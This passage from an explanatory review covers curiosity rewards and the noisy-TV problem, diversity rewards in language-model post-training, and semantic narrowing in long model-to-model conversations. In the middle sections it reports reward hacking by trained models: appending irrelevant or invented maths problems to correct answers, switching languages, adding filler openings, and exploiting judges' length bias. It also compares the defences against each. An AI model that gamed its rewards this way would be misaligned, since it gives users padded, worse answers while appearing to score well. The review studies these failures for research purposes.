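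Random network distillation trains the agent's network to copy a second network's output for the current observation, so it doesn't have to predict the future. The second network has fixed random weights, so the right answer for a given picture never changes, and even a randomly chosen picture becomes predictable once the agent has seen it often enough. But static keeps producing pictures that the agent has never seen. Bhaskara and Wang gave this method the agent's position in one test and the pixels in another. The final error was 2.22 with the position and 6.84 with the pixels, so the method worked only when somebody knew in advance to leave the noise out of its input, as with behaviour descriptors.

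### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues had the prediction network estimate how noisy each part of the next observation would be. For each pixel,

reward = squared error − η × predicted variance

and the agent averages this over all pixels. A random pixel has an error of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so with η = 1 its reward is zero once the network has learned the variance. The researchers set η to 2 for Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, which would turn the reward for that pixel into a penalty of 0.25.

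But ignorance can look like noise. A network that guesses 0.5 for a pixel that is always 1 also has an error of 0.25, and might predict a variance of 0.25 to match. The agent would then get no reward for something it could easily learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not separate ignorance from noise cleanly, and that its noise estimates could become less reliable in unfamiliar territory, where an exploring agent most needs them.

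In a simple grid world, adding a television that the agent could switch on barely affected their method, but agents driven by ordinary curiosity reached far fewer places. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, their method did best when there was a television, but without one it did worse than inverse-dynamics curiosity and random network distillation. Their method was applied to raw pixels, a weaker representation, which partly explains its worse results without a television.

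### Counting steps instead of measuring distance

Agents can also earn a reward for distance from observations in memory, as in the nearest-neighbour scores for research ideas. Plain distance fails on static too, because new static stays far from the static in memory. Two random pictures of 200 black or white pixels differ in 100 pixels on average. Even if the agent has 200 such pictures in memory, the closest one will typically differ from a new picture in about 80 pixels, whereas a fixed picture matches the agent's memory of it exactly.

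Savinov and colleagues replaced this distance with the number of steps needed to get from one observation to another. Every channel on the television is one button press away from every other, so changing channels should earn nothing, however different the pictures look. They trained a network on pairs of observations from the agent's own experience to predict whether the two were within a few steps of each other. At each step the network compares the current observation with those stored in memory during the current attempt, and gives each a score near 1 if it seems close in steps and near 0 if it seems far. In attempts of fixed length,

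reward = α × (0.5 − F)

where α is a constant and F is the 90th percentile of these scores. The researchers would have preferred the maximum in theory, but a single mistake by the network could distort it.

With no task reward, this agent scored 475 for the area covered, compared with 72 for inverse-dynamics curiosity. The network had two parts, one that embedded the observations and one that compared the embeddings. When Savinov and colleagues left the embedding part untrained, the agent still scored 392. When they replaced the comparison part with a simple dot product, the score fell to 48, below the 191 of an agent without curiosity. They later found that a dot product could predict reachability as well as the full network, but it needed embeddings trained for this comparison, with a separately trained network for each of the two observations.

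The researchers also covered a quarter of the agent's view with a television. In one version, the static changed only when the agent chose a special action. The table shows each agent's average reward for reaching goals.

| Intrinsic reward | No television | Static on demand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 9.8 |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 23.8 | 7.6 |
| Reachability | 26.2 | 14.8 |
| True area covered | 56.7 | 39.3 |

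Reachability held up better than prediction error, but even the agent without curiosity lost almost two thirds of its reward. The agent in the last row also lost reward, although its bonus was based on its true coordinates, not the screen. Much of the loss must therefore have come from the harder task rather than a flawed curiosity reward, since part of the view was hidden and the agents had an extra action that did nothing useful.

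### Explaining an outcome in hindsight

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) starts with a bet on a hidden die. Somebody who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the result, but can work out afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five. That fact fully explains the loss, so more bets would teach the person nothing about how the game works.

In their method, a second network encodes the outcome as a short vector, and the prediction network reconstructs the outcome from this vector, the earlier observation and the action. The agent's reward depends largely on the remaining error. For a random pixel, the vector can contain the pixel's value, which brings the error to zero.

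Without a further rule, the hint could contain the whole outcome, and the agent would never earn a reward. Jarrett and colleagues therefore penalise hints that are statistically related to the earlier observation and the action. The value of a random pixel is unrelated to either, so the hint can include it without penalty. But if a lamp is always on in one room and always off in another, a hint that recorded its state would reveal which room the agent was in. That hint would be penalised, so the prediction network has to learn about the lamp instead.

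They added this to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity method that scales predicted and actual embeddings to length one, so its error is exactly twice their cosine distance. In a small maze where one action filled the screen with noise, BYOL-Explore chose that action endlessly, while the version with hindsight explored as well as it did without noise. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, they made the agent's controls occasionally repeat the previous action. With no task reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, but the hindsight version explored most of the rooms. It also did as well as the original when the controls worked normally.

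The hindsight version also scored far higher on Bank Heist, but that result is harder to interpret. Jarrett and colleagues measured exploration by game score, and the trapped agent in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' experiment had scored well.

### Rewarding progress

A more general answer is to reward the agent for getting better at predicting. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes how its author arrived at this idea. In 1990 he rewarded prediction error, optimistically assuming that a predictor would improve wherever its error was high. By 1991 he had switched to rewarding improvement, because an agent rewarded for error would keep returning to noise. An agent rewarded for improvement earns nothing in a dark room, where it can already predict everything it sees, or in front of static, which it can't learn to predict.

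Noise can look like learning when improvement is measured on a single observation. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a network predicts 0.5. If the pixel turns out to be 1 and the network moves its prediction to 0.6, its squared error on that observation falls from 0.25 to 0.16, but its average error on future values rises to 0.26. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, an agent rewarded for this kind of one-step improvement finished with an error of 2.94, worse than the 2.35 for random movement. They attribute this to the noise in a measurement based on a single observation.

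Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid testing the network on what it has just learned. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, updates the prediction network at intervals and measures its error on each new observation before adding that observation to the training data. The reward is

expected log error of the previous network − log error of the current network

where the error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual observations. A second network, trained on a record of past errors, estimates the first term.

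For the random pixel, both the previous and the current network should predict 0.5. The error is 0.25 whether the pixel turns out to be 0 or 1, so the reward is log 0.25 − log 0.25 = 0. For a pixel that is always 1, if the prediction has improved from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward is log 0.25 − log 0.04, or 1.83 with natural logarithms. It drops to zero when the prediction stops improving. Because of the logarithm, the reward depends only on the proportion by which the error falls. Improving the prediction from 0.98 to 0.99 gives a reward of 1.39, the same as improving it from 0.8 to 0.9, so the agent could still get large rewards for refining predictions that are already accurate.

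Hou and colleagues prove that this reward is zero exactly when the network has gained no information, assuming that the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from one observation to the next. They say other cases are difficult to analyse. A pixel that is either 0 or 1 breaks the bell-curve assumption, though the reward still works in that example. In several of their experiments the noise was random photographs, which don't fit the assumption either.

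One test used pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress reward fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps and favoured the random digits for a while. EDT, a more recent memory method that estimates distance in time, kept giving the random digits a higher reward, so measuring distance in time does not always remove the attraction of noise.

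Hou and colleagues also used a control task called MountainCar. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 combinations and counted how many each agent reached. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The table compares their method with five others, including one that rewards disagreement between several prediction networks.

| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
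|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between networks | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from memory (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced exploration the least for learning progress, but several other methods explored more without noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because each method had only five runs and coverage with learning progress varied widely between runs. In a three-dimensional maze, learning progress covered the most ground under two kinds of noise, while EDT was slightly ahead without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, learning progress reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation.

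Bhaskara and Wang's own method learns how much error will remain after training and rewards only error above that level. Its final error was 1.86 in their grid, the only place they tested it. Only a version given the true noise level did better, at 1.74. In all of these papers, the researchers' own method did well in tests they had designed, so the rankings are less certain than the shared finding that raw prediction error fails when there is noise.

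### From curiosity to creativity scores

Prediction error and semantic distance are different quantities, even when both are computed from embeddings. If a door always leads from a dark corridor to a sunny garden, the two consecutive views are far apart, but an agent can predict the garden after a few visits. A display that shows a 3 or an 8 at random stays unpredictable, even though the two images look similar. Prediction error also shrinks as the predictor learns, whereas the embedding models that score creativity tests don't learn from the answers, so random nouns get the same high score however many lists the program has already scored.

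Neither calculation separates a meaningful difference from an arbitrary one. The curiosity experiments also give reason to doubt that a better general-purpose embedding would be enough to fix this. Inverse-dynamics features were designed to discard irrelevant detail, but agents still found noise that the features didn't filter out. Savinov and colleagues had more success by training the comparison itself to make a distinction that mattered for exploration. For research ideas, the equivalent would be training a model to judge whether two papers use the same method, instead of whether they use similar words.

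Learning progress is harder to transfer because it needs a learner that sees many examples from the same source. With only one word list or story, the learner has no further examples on which to improve. A researcher could train a model on some of a writer's stories and measure how much better it then predicts the others. Random text would score zero, but the result would depend heavily on the model's earlier training.

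Schmidhuber welcomes that dependence. He argues that listeners should prefer a song that is unfamiliar enough to contain a new pattern but familiar enough for them to find it, and that which songs meet both conditions depends on the listener's musical education. He extends the idea to painting, jokes and science, but his argument about the arts is informal, and he proposes experiments on people to test it.

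Even a perfect measure of learning progress would not measure usefulness. The learnable half of Bhaskara and Wang's grid showed patterns of black and white pixels that served no purpose outside the experiment. They were learnable because each cell's picture stayed the same and neighbouring cells showed shifted copies of one another. An agent could earn rewards by learning them, just as it could by memorising a telephone directory. Schmidhuber says that interest, in his sense, need not be connected to outside rewards, and that he assumes a better understanding of the world will help with later tasks. In Bank Heist, Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method freed the agent from its trap and the agent explored more of the maze, but it scored worse in the game.

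## Rewarding language models for diverse answers

Unlike curious agents, whose task rewards are rare, language models in training get a reward for every answer. Over time they settle on the few kinds of answer that earn the most. Some developers therefore add a reward for answers that differ from one another, often using embeddings to measure the difference.

### Why training narrows a model's answers

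Instruction tuning tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers, and further training with rewards can reduce it more. A common method of training with rewards is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores each one regardless of whether it differs from the others, and training makes the above-average answers more likely and the rest less likely.

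In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how GRPO training affected the variety of answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The model's average number of distinct answers per question on NoveltyBench fell from 5.28 to 2.08. A larger Llama model started with less variety, and its average fell less, from 2.95 to 2.31.

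Other kinds of further training also make fiction more predictable. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two model families through training on example answers and then on preferences. They used a model from the other family to measure how surprising each family's stories were. By this measure, the trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token (a word or part of a word) in one family and 24% to 25% less in the other. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety more than training on examples did.

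Part of the explanation is mathematical. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a constant β sets the weight of the penalty. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, work on image generators, but the formula they give for the ideal result applies to text as well:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. If β is 0.02, the first becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the second, even though the second is nearly as good. The penalty preserves variety only among answers with almost equal rewards.

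GRPO can exaggerate small differences further, because the usual version divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. Scores of 0.80 and 0.81 then become −1 and 1, just as scores of 0 and 1 would. When Li and colleagues removed this step, the number of distinct answers rose from 3.35 to 5.49 with their diversity reward, but only from 2.08 to 2.28 with a quality reward alone. Removing the step was therefore not enough by itself to restore variety.

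### Measuring spread as a volume

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, add a reward for spread. Their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), works in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt, normally four.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector of length one.
3. The program puts the dot product of every pair of vectors into a table, the similarity matrix L.
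4. It computes the determinant of L, which equals the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span.

The training objective is then

total quality reward + α × log det(L)

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The constant α sets the weight of diversity. For two answers with a cosine similarity of c, the determinant is 1 − c², so it is 0.19 when c is 0.9 and 1 when the vectors are perpendicular.

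Chen and colleagues chose the determinant because mean pairwise distance can reward a model for repeating itself. The table shows two sets of four answers.

| Set of answers | Mean pairwise distance | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of identical answers, pointing in opposite directions | 1.33 | 0 |
| Four perpendicular answers | 1.00 | 1 |

In the first set, two of the six pairs have a distance of 0 and the other four have a distance of 2, so the mean is 8/6. All four vectors lie on one line and enclose no volume. This set has the higher mean distance, although it contains only two different answers.

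The problem can also arise when the embeddings don't point in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives two answers twice each, and the two are 0.9 apart. The mean distance is 4 × 0.9 / 6 = 0.6. Four different answers that are all 0.5 apart have a mean of only 0.5, so the repeated answers score higher again. The determinant is 0 for the repeated answers and 0.31 for the different ones. In general, two answers given twice each have a higher mean distance than four equally spaced answers if the two are more than 1.5 times as far apart as the four.

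Chen and colleagues tested this by training models to recommend a city to visit and give a reason, then asking each model 100 times.

| Training reward | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Quality and mean pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each |

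With pairwise distance, 85 of the 100 recommendations were for just two cities, as the theory predicts. The determinant brought in more cities, but 67 recommendations were still for the top two. The chance that two randomly chosen recommendations name the same city is 94% with quality only, 38% with pairwise distance and 29% with the determinant. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding a diversity reward of either kind. The embeddings also covered the reasons given for each recommendation, so a model could earn some of the reward by varying its reasons instead of its cities.

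The determinant's advantage is also smaller in practice than in the first table. When two answers are identical, the determinant is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity, which would disrupt training. Chen and colleagues therefore add 1 to each diagonal entry of L, giving det(L + I). Four identical answers then score 5, two perpendicular pairs of identical answers score 9, and four perpendicular answers score 16. On the logarithmic scale used in training, two perpendicular answers given twice each earn about half of the possible gain over one answer given four times.

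The model also writes each answer without seeing the others, so it cannot deliberately choose something different. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives each of six answers a numbered role during training, such as "You are role 3", so the model can learn to associate each number with a different kind of answer. Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original.

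### What the determinant reward improved

Chen and colleagues' method succeeded most clearly on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Pass@10, the share of problems for which at least one of ten answers is right, rose from 87.9% with quality-only training to 91.2% with the method's default setting of α = 1. The share of single answers that were right hardly changed, from 76.8% to 76.3%. With α = 5, pass@10 reached 93.3% and the share of single answers that were right reached 77.7%.

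This is good evidence of useful variety, because random text doesn't solve maths problems. A model with ten attempts may succeed by trying different approaches, but gains nothing by repeating the same mistake. The gain did not require embeddings, though, since a rival method that rewards randomness in word choice reached 92.6% on the same measure. That method did worse on Dolly, a collection of general instructions, where its quality score averaged 4.71, compared with 5.92 for DQO and 5.65 for quality-only training.

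The Dolly scores are weaker evidence than the maths results. They come from a reward model that also supplied the quality reward during training, so they could have risen partly because the language model learned which answers that reward model scores highly.

### Correct answers with other problems attached

Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler quality reward for the maths problems, which checked only whether the final answer was right. The model learned to solve the problem and then add something irrelevant. In one problem, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than her silver coins, and the task is to find how many coins she has in total. The model correctly answered 110, then went on to a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and began to solve that too.

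The checker gave full marks because the answer to Gretchen's coin problem was correct. The embedding covered the whole text, so adding different text to each answer increased the distance between their embeddings. The model therefore received both the correctness and diversity rewards without solving the problem in a second way.

Chen and colleagues first tried multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the answer, so that irrelevant text would reduce the reward. The model learned to add text loosely related to the prompt instead. For example, after correctly calculating that Bobby's lunches and breaks took five hours a week, it invented and solved another problem about how long Bobby had to walk his dog.

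A calculation shows why related additions can earn more credit under this rule. The program credits each answer with the logarithm of det(L + I) for the whole group, minus the same quantity for the group without that answer. Suppose all four solutions have the same embedding as the prompt, and each addition has twice the solution's weight in the combined embedding. Unrelated additions are perpendicular to the prompt, and related ones have a cosine of 0.5 with it. The additions' components perpendicular to the prompt are also perpendicular to one another.

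| Answer | Diversity credit | Similarity to prompt | Credit × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Solution and unrelated problem | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Solution and related problem | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

Unrelated additions get the highest reward when the similarity factor is left out. Including the factor gives related additions the highest reward, but both kinds still get more than stopping at the solution. As in the cued word test, embeddings can show whether a text is on the right subject, but not whether it belongs in the answer.

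The behaviour disappeared when Chen and colleagues replaced the correctness check with a reward model that scored the entire response, so adding a dog problem could lower the quality score. They consider rewards based only on the final answer inherently vulnerable, but list the need for a reward model as a limitation because many training methods for reasoning depend on simple correctness checks. Learned reward models also have flaws, as Gao and colleagues' experiments showed.

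### Too much weight on being different

Even with a reward model, the balance between quality and diversity mattered. Chen and colleagues varied γ, the number they add to the diagonal of L, which is 1 by default. A larger γ reduces the objective's penalty for similar answers. For two answers, replacing an identical pair with a perpendicular one raises the log determinant by 0.29 when γ is 1 and by 1.75, about six times as much, when γ is 0.1.

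On Dolly, lowering γ to 0.1 raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.69 to 0.96, while the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. (The paper's main comparison gives 5.92 for the default setting, not 6.56.) The score for the best of ten answers also fell, from 8.74 to 6.38, so the extra variety did not help a user who could pick the best answer.

An intermediate value of 0.5 gave more variety and slightly higher quality (6.72) than the default. On GSM8K, setting γ to 0.1 lowered single-answer accuracy from 76.3% to 73.3% but raised pass@10 to 93.9%. Doubling α as well lowered single-answer accuracy to 63.5%. On both tasks, a designer who chose by diversity score alone would have picked the worst of these settings.

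### Which defence stops which trick

Other researchers have tried capping the diversity bonus, giving it only to good answers, or multiplying it by quality. These defences block different tricks. Suppose a correct final answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and the bonus is twice an answer's diversity. The usual solution has a diversity of 0.1, and a solution by a new method has 0.4. A correct solution with unrelated text attached has 0.9, as does a wrong answer in strange wording. If the bonus is capped at 0.5, the wrong answer gets less than the usual solution, but the correct solution with unrelated text still gets as much as the new method. Withholding the bonus when a reader of the whole answer finds it poor blocks both tricks, provided the reader recognises them.

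| Answer | Add bonus | Add capped bonus | Add only if correct | Multiply by diversity | Add only if whole answer is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual solution | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| New method | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Correct, with unrelated text | 2.8 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Wrong and strange | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If training simply adds a diversity bonus to the reward for correctness, a strange wrong answer can score higher than the usual correct one. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems with a diversity bonus based on the overlap of words or formulas instead of on embeddings. When they gave the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, the answers became extremely long and accuracy fell. A length penalty shortened the answers but did not restore accuracy.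 Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems.

Hu and colleagues also capped the bonus and reduced its weight during training. A cap doesn't detect irrelevant text, but once the bonus reaches the limit, adding more of that text no longer raises it. In the table, a new method and a padded solution get the same bonus under the cap, so the bonus doesn't favor the new method.

They also prove a theorem that their bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged. But by their own derivation, the bonus for a complete answer equals its diversity, discounted for length. Of two equally long correct answers, the more unusual one therefore earns more, so the bonus changes which answer is best. The protection against gaming has to come from the cap and the correctness condition.

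Chen and colleagues' exploit could still work under the correctness condition, because added text doesn't make the final answer wrong. Hu and colleagues' models seem to have avoided it, though it is unclear whether the cap, the falling weight or the different measure of diversity was responsible. A judge model whose criteria included relevance and efficiency ranked their solutions first in 76.4% of cases, which suggests that padding was not common.

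Multiplying quality by diversity also gives wrong answers no reward, but it still ranks the padded solution highest. Li and colleagues had this problem when they multiplied correctness by the share of four-word sequences that no other answer contained. Their maths model earned the bonus by switching languages or commenting on how difficult the problem was. It solved 22.5% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 23.4% for a model trained only on correctness.

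Their main method kept the multiplication but changed the measure. They trained a classifier to decide whether two answers are equivalent, and defined an answer's diversity as the share of the other answers not equivalent to it. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug", each of those two scores 2/3 and the others score 1. With a version for maths, first-attempt accuracy rose to 26.9%. On open-ended tasks, training with the classifier gave 5.49 distinct answers per question, compared with 3.59 for the four-word measure. Rephrasing a joke should not raise this score if the classifier recognises the same pun.

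Adding the classifier's score to the quality score, after putting both on the same scale, worked almost as well as multiplying them. Addition gave 5.23 distinct answers, and the two methods did about equally well on a creative writing benchmark. Multiplication's main advantage seems to be that it requires no choice of weight. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, simple addition with a weight of 1 produced only modest variety, while weights of 10 and 100 produced much more but lowered accuracy when the model answered in its different roles.

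Multiplying quality by diversity can reward repetition when quality scores are negative. A quality score of −2 becomes −0.4 for an answer with a diversity of 0.2, but stays at −2 for one with a diversity of 1, so repeating a bad answer scores higher than varying it. A method for image generators by He and colleagues avoids this by multiplying only the scores of above-average images, using the distance to the nearest other image in the group. This also keeps the model from producing bizarre images just to be different. The diversity of its images rose from 19.98 to 24.95 on one task with no loss on the score it was training for, although the researchers measured diversity by embedding distance too.

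### Gates that read the whole answer

Only the last column of the table ranks the padded solution below the usual one. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a check of this kind when training a model to rewrite worked maths solutions as training data. A rewrite earns a diversity bonus only if its final answer is right and a second language model rates its reasoning as sound. This excludes rewrites that reach the right answer through nonsense, but it excludes rewrites with an extra problem attached only if the second model marks irrelevant text as a fault.

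They also compute diversity only among the rewrites that pass, so a wrong one can't make the others look more unusual. Each rewrite's bonus is the amount by which it raises the group's mean pairwise distance, so a rewrite earns a bonus only if it is farther from the others than they are from one another. Four equally spaced rewrites earn no bonus, because removing any of them leaves the mean unchanged.

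*Forty Shades of Blue* gives an answer a diversity bonus only if its score from a reward model reaches a threshold. Each prompt has its own threshold, based on the scores of five answers the original model writes before training. The bonus is the distance to the nearest of the other five answers in the new answer's group, so two identical answers both get no bonus, however far away the rest are. This avoids the two-city problem without using a determinant.

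The version trained on diversity alone had the highest diversity and the lowest accuracy of all, and its accuracy collapsed when it answered in different roles. The gate prevented that collapse but did not stop every way of gaming the reward. The researchers needed a separate penalty to stop the model from mixing languages. The version trained from one base model, GLM-4-9B, added needless openings such as "As a model..." because the reward model gave long answers higher scores. Deleting these openings raised its NoveltyBench quality score from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the original model's 4.14.

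The reported gains in variety should also be read with caution. In the version that reasons before answering, the mean distance between answers to the same everyday prompt rose from 0.136 to 0.909, almost the distance between unrelated texts. The paper's quality figure for those prompts is accuracy on separate exams, taken without the roles, so it doesn't show whether the varied answers were any good. On NoveltyBench, which scores the answers themselves, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The version without reasoning had less extreme distances and improved on that benchmark, from 4.58 to 5.47.

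One of the paper's examples shows that more varied answers can fit the request less well. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model named six different books, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Four titles containing "night" look more like a habit of wording than a survey of acclaimed books, and not all of them are obvious choices for such lists.

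### Who judges the stories

Stories have no final answer to check, so the case for diversity rewards in creative writing depends heavily on the judge. Li and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter model scored 905 on EQ-Bench's creative writing test, compared with 659 after ordinary GRPO. It did best on criteria such as being interesting and original and avoiding clichés. But both judges were language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for this test and GPT-4o for their other writing comparisons.

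Nik Khah and Bahreini found that, in the two model families they studied, training made language-model judges more likely to be swayed by a story's length and by the order in which two stories appeared. Those judges had only 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more reliable. If a diversity reward also lengthened stories, a judge with this length bias could rate them as more creative even if they weren't.

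Chen and colleagues had people compare sets of four answers to 18 prompts, five of which asked for short stories, and rate which model's answers were more diverse, but not which were better. The determinant-trained model averaged 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 means no difference, so people noticed the added variety. The 18 pairs of published scores from people and a language-model judge correlate at only about 0.41, though Chen and colleagues call the two sets of ratings highly correlated.

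*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) offers a better starting point for measuring the quality of stories. It contains pairs of Reddit stories labeled with human preferences, 43,827 for training and 2,480 for testing. In an online study, scores from reward models trained on these preferences also agreed with people's preferences among new stories written by language models. Such a reward model could provide the quality part of a reward that combines quality and diversity in fiction, though people would still need to read the results.

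## Long conversations between language models

When language models talk to one another, each message becomes part of the prompt for the next. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of models talk for 200 to 1,000 rounds to see whether the conversations would keep moving to new subjects or settle into one. They concluded that the models kept using new words while the range of meaning narrowed.

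Most groups consisted of three copies of one model. The prompt gave each copy a name and told it that it existed "in an infinite space with no constraints or rules", but set no topic or task. In each round, the copies spoke in random order and reacted to one another. Each could see the latest rounds and some older messages retrieved by search. Kong and colleagues usually ran each setup three times.

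### Four measures of variety

The researchers joined the text of every ten rounds into one document and embedded it with a model from OpenAI. They used four main measures:

- **Vocabulary** is the number of different words in the run so far.
- **Distance from the start** is the cosine distance between a ten-round document and the first one in the same run.
- **Distance between runs** is the average cosine distance between documents from the same ten rounds of separate runs.
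- **The Vendi score** estimates how many different items a set effectively contains.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, defined the last one. For n items, the program puts the similarity of every pair into a table, divides the table by n and finds its eigenvalues. These numbers add up to one and describe how the vectors spread over independent directions. If λ stands for each eigenvalue in turn,

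Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ log λ)

For two items with a cosine similarity of c, the eigenvalues are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2.

| Similarity of the two items | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |

The Vendi score handles repetition better than mean pairwise distance does. If two perpendicular answers are each given twice, the score is 2, whereas a determinant would be 0. Friedman and Dieng found a molecule generator that ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi score because it kept producing near-duplicates. They warn that random noise can score highly, and advise using the score alongside a measure of quality.

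### More words, little movement

Vocabulary kept growing in ordinary runs. After 500 rounds a run contained 3,572 different words on average, slightly more than the 3,382 expected from drawing words at random with the same frequencies. But the text stayed close to where it began, at an average distance of 0.192 from the first ten rounds. The distance did not clearly rise further in the second half of the 1,000-round runs.

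A conversation can stay near its start without narrowing. The Vendi score is more relevant to narrowing, and it changed little. Kong and colleagues calculated it for random sets of ten very short passages and divided it by ten. The result fell from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last, or from about 7.2 effectively different passages to 7.0. "Collapse" is a strong word for this small but statistically reliable fall.

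The researchers used Reddit discussions for comparison. The first two rows below compare single messages from 2,000 Reddit threads with messages from ordinary model runs. The other two compare passages of equal length from human and model discussions of the same six questions.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from first message to second | 0.690 | 0.283 |
| Distance from first message to 92nd | 0.748 | 0.458 |
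| Average distance from first passage | 0.507 | 0.367 |
| Vendi score, divided by number of passages | 0.562 | 0.249 |

People's messages varied more than the models' on every measure. The differences shrank but persisted when Kong and colleagues adjusted for message length and, in the six matched discussions, for the number of contributors. Most of the gap had appeared by the second message, and it then narrowed from 0.41 to 0.29, so long interaction can't be its main cause. Reddit threads are also an odd model of conversation, since many commenters answer the original question and ignore one another. In addition, a joke or an irrelevant remark can add as much distance as an idea.

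### Why random text scored low

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of intervention to make the conversations more varied, including changing the temperature, which was normally 0.9. In one model, raising it from 0 to 2 multiplied the vocabulary about 36-fold, while the average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Much of the text at temperature 2 was gibberish. By the second round of one run, Microsoft's Phi-4 was producing strings such as "pang identifier 16 termed Pentagon".

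The effect varied between models. The table shows how the distances at temperature 2 differed from those at 0.9.

| Model | Distance from start | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | −0.145 | −0.340 |
| GPT-4-mini | −0.089 | −0.246 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.007 | −0.080 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.047 | +0.019 |

Only Phi-4's two falls and GPT-4-mini's fall between runs were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No model showed a significant rise, which seems to contradict the high scores of random nouns in the unrelated-words test.

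One difference is what the program compares. The word test compares single words, but Kong and colleagues compared documents thousands of words long, and long stretches of noise can resemble each other even if they have no words in common. Suppose again that every word vector has length one, that a shared part makes up a fifth of its squared length, and that the remaining parts are perpendicular. If the program adds up the vectors in each of two separate sets of n random words, the distance between the sums is

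4 / (n + 4)

The distance is 0.8 for single words, 0.29 for ten and 0.004 for a thousand. Modern embedding models do more than add up words, so this only illustrates how averaging can hide a large vocabulary.

Length can affect embedding similarity in ordinary text too. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) compares the same 20,000 comments cut to different lengths. With one embedding model, their similarity rose from 0.452 at ten words to 0.612 at 150. It also rose with a second model but hardly changed with a third. The experiment did not include the embedding model that Kong and colleagues used.

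The reference point also differs. If a run is gibberish from the second round, the program compares later gibberish with earlier gibberish. The same text might look very different if the program compared it with a coherent conversation, though this too would depend on the embedding model. In *Benchmarking LLM powered Chatbots* (2023), random words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 to correct answers with one model and about 0 with another.

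Kong and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that the models can't develop a new direction from one message to the next once a conversation becomes incoherent. That may well be true, but it would not by itself explain why independent runs of gibberish look so alike.

### Nonsense that differed from run to run

Another intervention trained Qwen-7B, a small model from Alibaba, to move away from what it and the others had already said. At each turn the model wrote six candidate messages, and a program scored each one:

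reward = 0.7 × log(1 − similarity to recent messages) + 0.3 × log(1 − similarity to the start)

"Recent" meant the previous two rounds and the other copies' messages in the current round, and "the start" meant the first three rounds. The researchers trained the model on these rewards using GRPO, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

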